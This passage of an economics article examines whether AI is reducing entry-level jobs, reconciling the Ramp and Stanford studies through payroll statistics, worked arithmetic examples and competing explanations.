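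Lichtenberg warns that the layoffs and the construction jobs are not comparable, because the layoff count omits hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. Construction jobs also end when the building is finished. Few of the people who lost jobs in customer service or graphic design could easily become electricians, and the same is largely true of graduates looking for a first office job.

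In May, Challenger counted a record 38,579 job cuts that employers attributed to AI, about 40% of all cuts that month, but in October it counted only 1,265. Yet Sarah Dong, one of the Goldman economists, wrote that AI's effect had become "increasingly visible in recent months" (Wilkins, 2026, *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*). She and her colleagues see weaker employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of technology. Unemployment among young technology workers has risen above the rate for technology workers in general. Employment in these jobs can weaken even as layoffs fall if employers mostly adjust by hiring fewer people.

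Her colleague Joseph Briggs has found that companies historically waited for downturns to lay off workers replaced by automation, according to *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026). If that holds for AI, the low number of layoffs is weak evidence of what employers will do in the next recession.

### What job totals can reveal about beginners

The November figures, published on 4 December, show how little one can conclude from a monthly total. Employers cut 6,000 jobs when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000 (CBS News, *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026), yet unemployment fell to 4.0%. Economist Carl Weinberg called the report "awesomely strong" because hardly any idle people were left to hire (Rainey, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, 2026). Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union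 called it "shocking" (Inquisitr, *US economy loses 6,000 jobs in November as unemployment falls to 4%*, 2026).

Both read a lot into one month. The Bureau of Labor Statistics treats a monthly change in payrolls as statistically significant only if it is about 122,000 or more. November's loss of 6,000 is statistically indistinguishable from zero and even from the gain of 90,000 that forecasters expected. The Economist's million jobs, spread over three and a half years, come to about 24,000 a month, far too few to stand out in any monthly report.

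Sampling error matters less over several years, because the bureau corrects its payroll figures every year against nearly complete tax records. The preliminary correction for March 2026 was only 79,000 jobs, or 0.1%. The difficulty then is estimating what employment would have been without AI. According to Rainey, the labour force shrank by a million people over the past year, which is as large as The Economist's whole estimate and has many causes besides AI.

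A shrinking labour force can also lower the unemployment rate without anyone finding work. In October, 7.07 million people were unemployed in a labour force of 170.68 million, a rate of 4.14%. The labour force then lost 178,000 people in November. If all of them had been unemployed people who gave up looking, the rate would have fallen to 4.04%, and that alone would have lowered the published figure from 4.1% to 4.0%. The actual flows were certainly more mixed, but six million people outside the labour force said in October that they wanted a job.

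National totals limit how large the job losses from AI could be, because a net loss of several million jobs would have made employment and unemployment look very different. The figures behind SIEPR's comparison of occupations are also hard to reconcile with mass layoffs in exposed work. They show that unemployment has risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed occupations and 0.85 in the least exposed.

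Counts of jobs across the economy are much less informative about entry-level jobs, mainly because the payroll survey behind the monthly total does not record workers' ages or seniority. It reports "production and nonsupervisory" employees separately, but they make up about 82% of private-sector staff and include many experienced people. The household survey records age, but it is so much smaller that even a monthly change in total employment has to be about 650,000 to be statistically significant.

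The household survey also counts new entrants, who are unemployed people who have never worked. There were 702,000 in August, 818,000 in September and 778,000 in October. Of the official totals, this comes closest to counting people looking for a first job, but it includes teenagers who want weekend work. The monthly changes are also small enough to be noise.

Even an accurate job total would not show what Gould was worried about, because it reflects only the difference between hires and departures. The economy would add 50,000 jobs in a month if employers hired 5.5 million people and 5.45 million left, or if they hired 4.5 million and 4.45 million left. In the second case, though, people looking for their first job would have a million fewer openings to compete for.

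## Whether the Ramp and Stanford results contradict each other

Only the Stanford study is about young workers. The Ramp paper has no figures by age, and the two teams also made different choices at almost every other step. In October, the investor Palihapitiya (2026) nonetheless wrote in *What AI spend does to headcount* that two studies about young workers and AI had "reached opposite answers".

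| | Kharazian and colleagues | Brynjolfsson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Firms, by when they start paying for AI | Occupations, by how many of their tasks AI could do |
| Workers | Lowest two of seven seniority levels, any age | Ages 22 to 25, any seniority, full-time only |
| Comparison | Firms that later adopt AI with similar intensity | Young workers in less exposed occupations |
| Firm size | Heavy adopters average 27 employees | Mostly larger firms, few with under ten employees |
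| Weighting | Every firm counts equally | Every worker counts equally |
| Period | First 24 months after adoption, with data to February 2026 | November 2022 to June 2026 |
| Headline | 12% more entry-level staff than at the comparison firms | 19% below where employment would be had it kept pace |

The difference between seniority and age matters because many entry-level workers may be over 25. Entry-level jobs are 37% of the total at Ramp's heavy adopters, whereas workers aged 22 to 25 are less than a tenth of the ADP panel. If heavy adopters had a similar age mix to the panel, one with 27 employees would have ten entry-level staff but only two or three people aged 22 to 25. Start-ups probably employ more young people than that. Still, the 12% amounts to one extra junior employee at a firm of that size, and that person could easily be 30.

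Neither figure is an estimate of AI's effect on all entry-level jobs. The Ramp estimate leaves out firms that never buy AI, and the Stanford economists don't claim that AI caused the gap they measure. Both figures also compare two groups, so anyone who moves from one group to the other counts twice. Suppose 1,000 young people work in exposed occupations and 1,000 in less exposed ones, and then 50 move from customer service to nursing. The groups now number 950 and 1,050, so the kept-pace gap is 1 − 950 ÷ 1,050, or 9.5%, although the same number of young people have jobs. In the Ramp study, a heavy adopter might hire a junior away from a firm that adopts later. If both firms started with ten juniors, they now have 11 and nine, a difference of 22%, although the total number of junior jobs hasn't changed.

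### An example in which both findings hold

An exposed occupation might have 1,000 young workers, 50 of them at firms that spend heavily on AI. If Ramp's 12% applies to young workers and means actual growth, those firms go from 50 young workers to 56. If the occupation loses 11% of its young workers overall, as the more exposed occupations did in the Stanford data, 890 remain. The other firms must then have gone from 950 to 834, a fall of about 12%.

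The example treats the 12% as actual growth, but Ramp's figure is relative to firms that adopt later, which may be losing young workers too. If the total is still 890, but the heavy adopters end up with 12% more young workers than they would have had at the other firms' growth rate, then the other firms fall from 950 to about 840 and the heavy adopters fall from 50 to 49.5. Both findings hold even though neither group has added young workers.

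The result depends on how few young people work at heavy adopters. If half of the 1,000 did, and those firms grew by 12%, the other firms would have to lose 34% of their young workers, which would be some reason to doubt one of the studies. But 5% is probably too high. Based on the averages Kharazian and colleagues publish, heavy adopters employ about 1.8% of all staff in Ramp's own sample and 2.3% of the engineers.

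The two results are therefore compatible, but the arithmetic doesn't show that either is correct, or that AI is responsible for either.

### Four problems with comparing adopters

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call comparisons between adopting and non-adopting firms a promising way to learn about AI's causal effects, but they list four difficulties: firms choose whether to adopt, researchers measure adoption poorly, firms may change their hiring in anticipation, and adoption at one firm affects the rest of the market. For these difficulties they cite *AI and Labor Around the World*, a 2026 working paper by Chandar (one of the Stanford authors) and the economist Bouke Klein Teeselink.

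Expanding firms may buy AI for reasons that also lead them to hire, and Ramp's researchers can only partly account for this. The Stanford comparison avoids the problem because an occupation's exposure score does not depend on what any employer decides. But it depends on the assumption that, without AI, exposed occupations would have done as well as the rest.

Ramp's spending data are a better measure of AI adoption than most. Chandar (2025), in *AI and Labor Markets*, asked whether 1% of a firm's staff must use AI for the firm to count as an adopter, or 10%, and whether using the free version counts. Estimates of adoption vary widely depending on the answers. In late 2025 a Census Bureau survey found that 18% of American firms used AI, while the Atlanta Fed's survey of executives put the figure at about 78%. Chandar thought business spending data looked promising, and Kharazian says in his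 newsletter that a Stanford paper called such data ideal and cited Ramp's.

Spending records still miss staff who use free tools or their own accounts. If AI raised employment by 10% wherever people used it, and 40% of the comparison firms used it without paying, the measured difference would be only 6%. This error would make Ramp's estimate too small, but it couldn't create an apparent gain if there was no real one.

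The estimate could be too high if firms hold back on hiring before they adopt AI. A firm with 30 employees might lose two and leave their posts vacant while it decides whether coding agents could do the work. If it then buys the agents but fills the posts anyway, it will have grown by 7% since adoption, from 28 employees to 30, but will be no larger than it was originally. Firms that adopt later might also hold back on hiring while they see what AI can do, which would make the early adopters look better by comparison. Hosseini and Lichtinger, the Harvard economists who found declines in junior employment at adopters, suggested that some firms cut hiring before they had put AI to use.

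### Customers taken from other firms

The effect of AI adopters' growth on other firms could matter most for interpreting Ramp's result. Palihapitiya reports that one of the Stanford economists suspects adopters are growing by taking customers from firms that don't adopt. He doesn't name the economist, but Brynjolfsson had raised the same possibility in his reply to the Ramp study. The August paper by Brynjolfsson and his co-authors discusses only the related possibility that jobs have moved to firms outside the ADP panel.

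Suppose two bookkeeping firms each have 20 employees and 100 clients. One buys AI and can then serve 100 clients with 16 people. It lowers its prices and wins 40 clients from the other firm. With 140 clients, it now needs 22.4 employees, 12% more than before. The other firm needs only 12 for its remaining 60. Together they employ 34.4 people instead of 40, a fall of 14%.

A study of the first firm would correctly find that it grew after buying AI, and AI would have caused that growth. But it would be wrong to conclude that AI creates bookkeeping jobs. If lower prices instead brought in 60 new clients who had previously done their own books, and the first firm took none from its rival, it would need 25.6 employees and total employment would rise.

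Kharazian and colleagues don't test whether adopters took business from rivals, and they have no sales figures to test it with. Their comparison with firms that never adopted AI can't settle the question either. If those firms were losing customers, heavy adopters should look better against them than against later adopters. The entry-level estimate is almost the same in both comparisons, but the effect could be too small to detect. Never adopters in the sample employ about 1.65 million people, so even if all of the roughly 4,500 extra jobs at heavy adopters had come from them, they would have lost only 0.3% of their staff. Many of the adopters' rivals may also not be Ramp customers.

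The small size of heavy adopters also limits how much of the Stanford gap they could explain by taking customers from other firms. In the example with 1,000 young workers, heavy adopters gained six and other firms lost 116, so this could explain six of those losses, or about 5%. It could explain more only if many other AI users, including larger ones, were also winning business from their rivals.

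It is also not obvious why lost customers would mainly hurt young people in exposed occupations. A firm that loses clients needs fewer people of every age. If it shrinks by not replacing those who leave, the number of young staff will fall first, but that should also happen in its less exposed jobs.

### What the other explanations predict

Three other accounts could reconcile the results. The table compares what they and the customers explanation imply.

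| Explanation | Ramp's 12% | The Stanford gap | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters win customers from other firms | A real gain that other firms' losses offset | Widest at firms competing with adopters | Non-adopters shrink most where heavy adopters are their rivals |
| Growing firms buy AI, which does little | Mostly growth that was coming anyway | Needs a separate cause | Firms that get AI by chance don't grow faster |
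| AI cuts junior work mainly at large firms | Real, but limited to small firms | Widest at large adopters | Junior losses increase with firm size |
| A weak hiring market hurts beginners | Could be real or selection | Narrows once hiring recovers | Less exposed jobs with similar entry routes decline too |

Chandar has suggested an experiment to help test whether AI itself makes adopters grow. An AI company could offer subscription discounts to randomly chosen firms and compare their later employment with that of firms that received no offer. He says the experiment should ideally have started in the early days of AI and run for months, if not years. The length matters because the gains in Ramp's results took six to twelve months to appear. The trial would also have to be very large. If the discount persuaded one firm in ten to use AI heavily, and heavy use raised headcount by 10%, average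 headcount across all the firms offered the discount would rise by only 1%.

If that experiment showed no effect, it would remove the main reason to think that AI adds junior jobs, but the Stanford gap would still be unexplained.

The idea that AI cuts junior work mainly at large firms fits more of the evidence. The ADP panel skews towards large employers, Ramp's heavy adopters are small, and the Harvard study found junior losses at adopters with several hundred employees on average. The Stanford economists also repeated their within-firm analysis with stricter and looser limits on firm size. The results suggest losses for young workers in the two most exposed fifths of occupations, but their precision varies between samples, so they don't establish whether larger firms cut more junior work.

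Further evidence comes from multinational companies, which are usually large. *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026) uses 1.25 billion job postings and 154 million employment records from 41 countries. It infers which companies have adopted AI from their advertisements for work involving generative AI, then follows those companies' foreign affiliates. An affiliate in Portugal probably has little say in when its parent company adopts AI, so the affiliate's own hiring plans should bias the results less than in most studies of adopters.

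The junior share of staff fell at these affiliates compared with similar affiliates of other companies, mainly because senior employment grew and much less because junior employment fell. If an affiliate with 40 juniors and 60 senior staff adds ten senior people, its junior share drops from 40% to 36% without anyone losing a job. Ramp's low-intensity adopters also shifted away from juniors, by about half a percentage point. Both results suggest that larger companies are putting more of their growth into experienced staff. That is bad for people looking for a first job, but milder than software replacing juniors.

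Chandar and Klein Teeselink report that senior employment shifted towards the occupations most exposed to AI. Junior employment may have shifted away from them, as in the Stanford data, but the estimates for juniors are only suggestive. The economists also find signs of modest growth in total employment and productivity at the affiliates, so AI may help a firm that adopts it to grow without giving beginners a larger part in that growth.

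A weak hiring market could produce the Stanford gap without AI. Hiring and departures have both fallen since 2022, which economists call "low hire, low fire". People who already have jobs are fairly safe, but it is harder to get a first one. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that this could hurt young people in exposed occupations more, because more of those jobs require a degree, so people enter them later.

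For instance, people might start work as accountants at 22 but as cleaners at 18. If all employers stop hiring for a year, the number of accountants aged 22 to 25 falls by a quarter, as in Iscenko and Curto Millet's calculation for a hiring freeze. The number of cleaners of that age stays the same, because those who turn 22 replace those who turn 26. So only the more exposed occupation loses workers in this age group, even though employers treat both the same way.

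In this case, the freeze would appear among cleaners aged 18 to 21. But the Stanford divergence also appears in that age group and in jobs that don't require a degree. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore conclude that firms in their sample cut hiring of exposed young workers by more than differences in entry age can explain. Yet the gap halves when they compare occupations with similar shares of graduates, so entry routes or something else about graduate jobs may account for a good part of it.

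The weak market could also make the Ramp result easier to misread. When most firms are barely hiring, the few that are expanding stand out more, and those are the firms most likely to be buying new software. In that case, neither result would be much evidence about AI. But the weak market and AI could also both be reducing entry-level hiring. A company reluctant to hire because of the economy may find that AI lets it manage without the trainee it would otherwise have needed.

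### Whether claims of harm are premature

A Brookings review of the research describes the evidence on AI and today's labour market as inconclusive, and claims of harm to particular groups of workers as premature. This is a more sceptical conclusion than either side's headlines. The review covers the 2025 version of the Stanford paper but not the Ramp study.

One reason is that measures of exposure disagree. Several clerical occupations score high on what AI could do but low on how much people in them use it. This is a fair warning, but it has less force against the Stanford finding now that the August 2026 version shows similar declines with five other measures. The disagreements can also be smaller than they sound. Kharazian and colleagues cite a comparison in which computer programmers rank in the 99th percentile on one measure and the 88th on another, but both would put them in the most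 exposed fifth. Chandar adds that if the scores were worthless, they should not predict employment changes at all.

That last argument works only up to a point, because a score can predict employment by picking out jobs that are doing badly for some other reason. The Brookings review lists other ways exposed occupations may differ, including pandemic hiring sprees, remote work, tariffs and reliance on immigrant workers. This objection is harder to answer, and the effect of adjusting for education shows that it is more than theoretical.

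The review also discusses work by Eckhardt and Goldschlag, who found that unemployment had risen less among workers in more exposed occupations. They used the Current Population Survey, whose sample is too small to study narrow age groups, so their result conflicts with a claim about exposed workers in general but not with one about 22-year-olds.

The author also argues that early findings are weak signals, because earlier technologies took years or decades to show up in economic data and AI itself keeps changing. But a slow start would be a reason to expect larger effects later, and it doesn't cast doubt on a decline that has already happened. The payroll records support the claim that young workers in exposed occupations have lost ground at ADP's clients, so "premature" fits only the claim that AI is the cause, which the records don't yet support. Chandar himself wrote in 2025 only that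 AI "may have contributed a meaningful amount" to the slowdown in entry-level hiring.

It is just as premature to conclude from the growth of Ramp's heavy adopters that AI does not threaten beginners' jobs. According to the review, fewer than a fifth of firms in the Census survey were using AI, and findings about early adopters may not hold for the rest. Ramp's heavy adopters are unusual even among early adopters.
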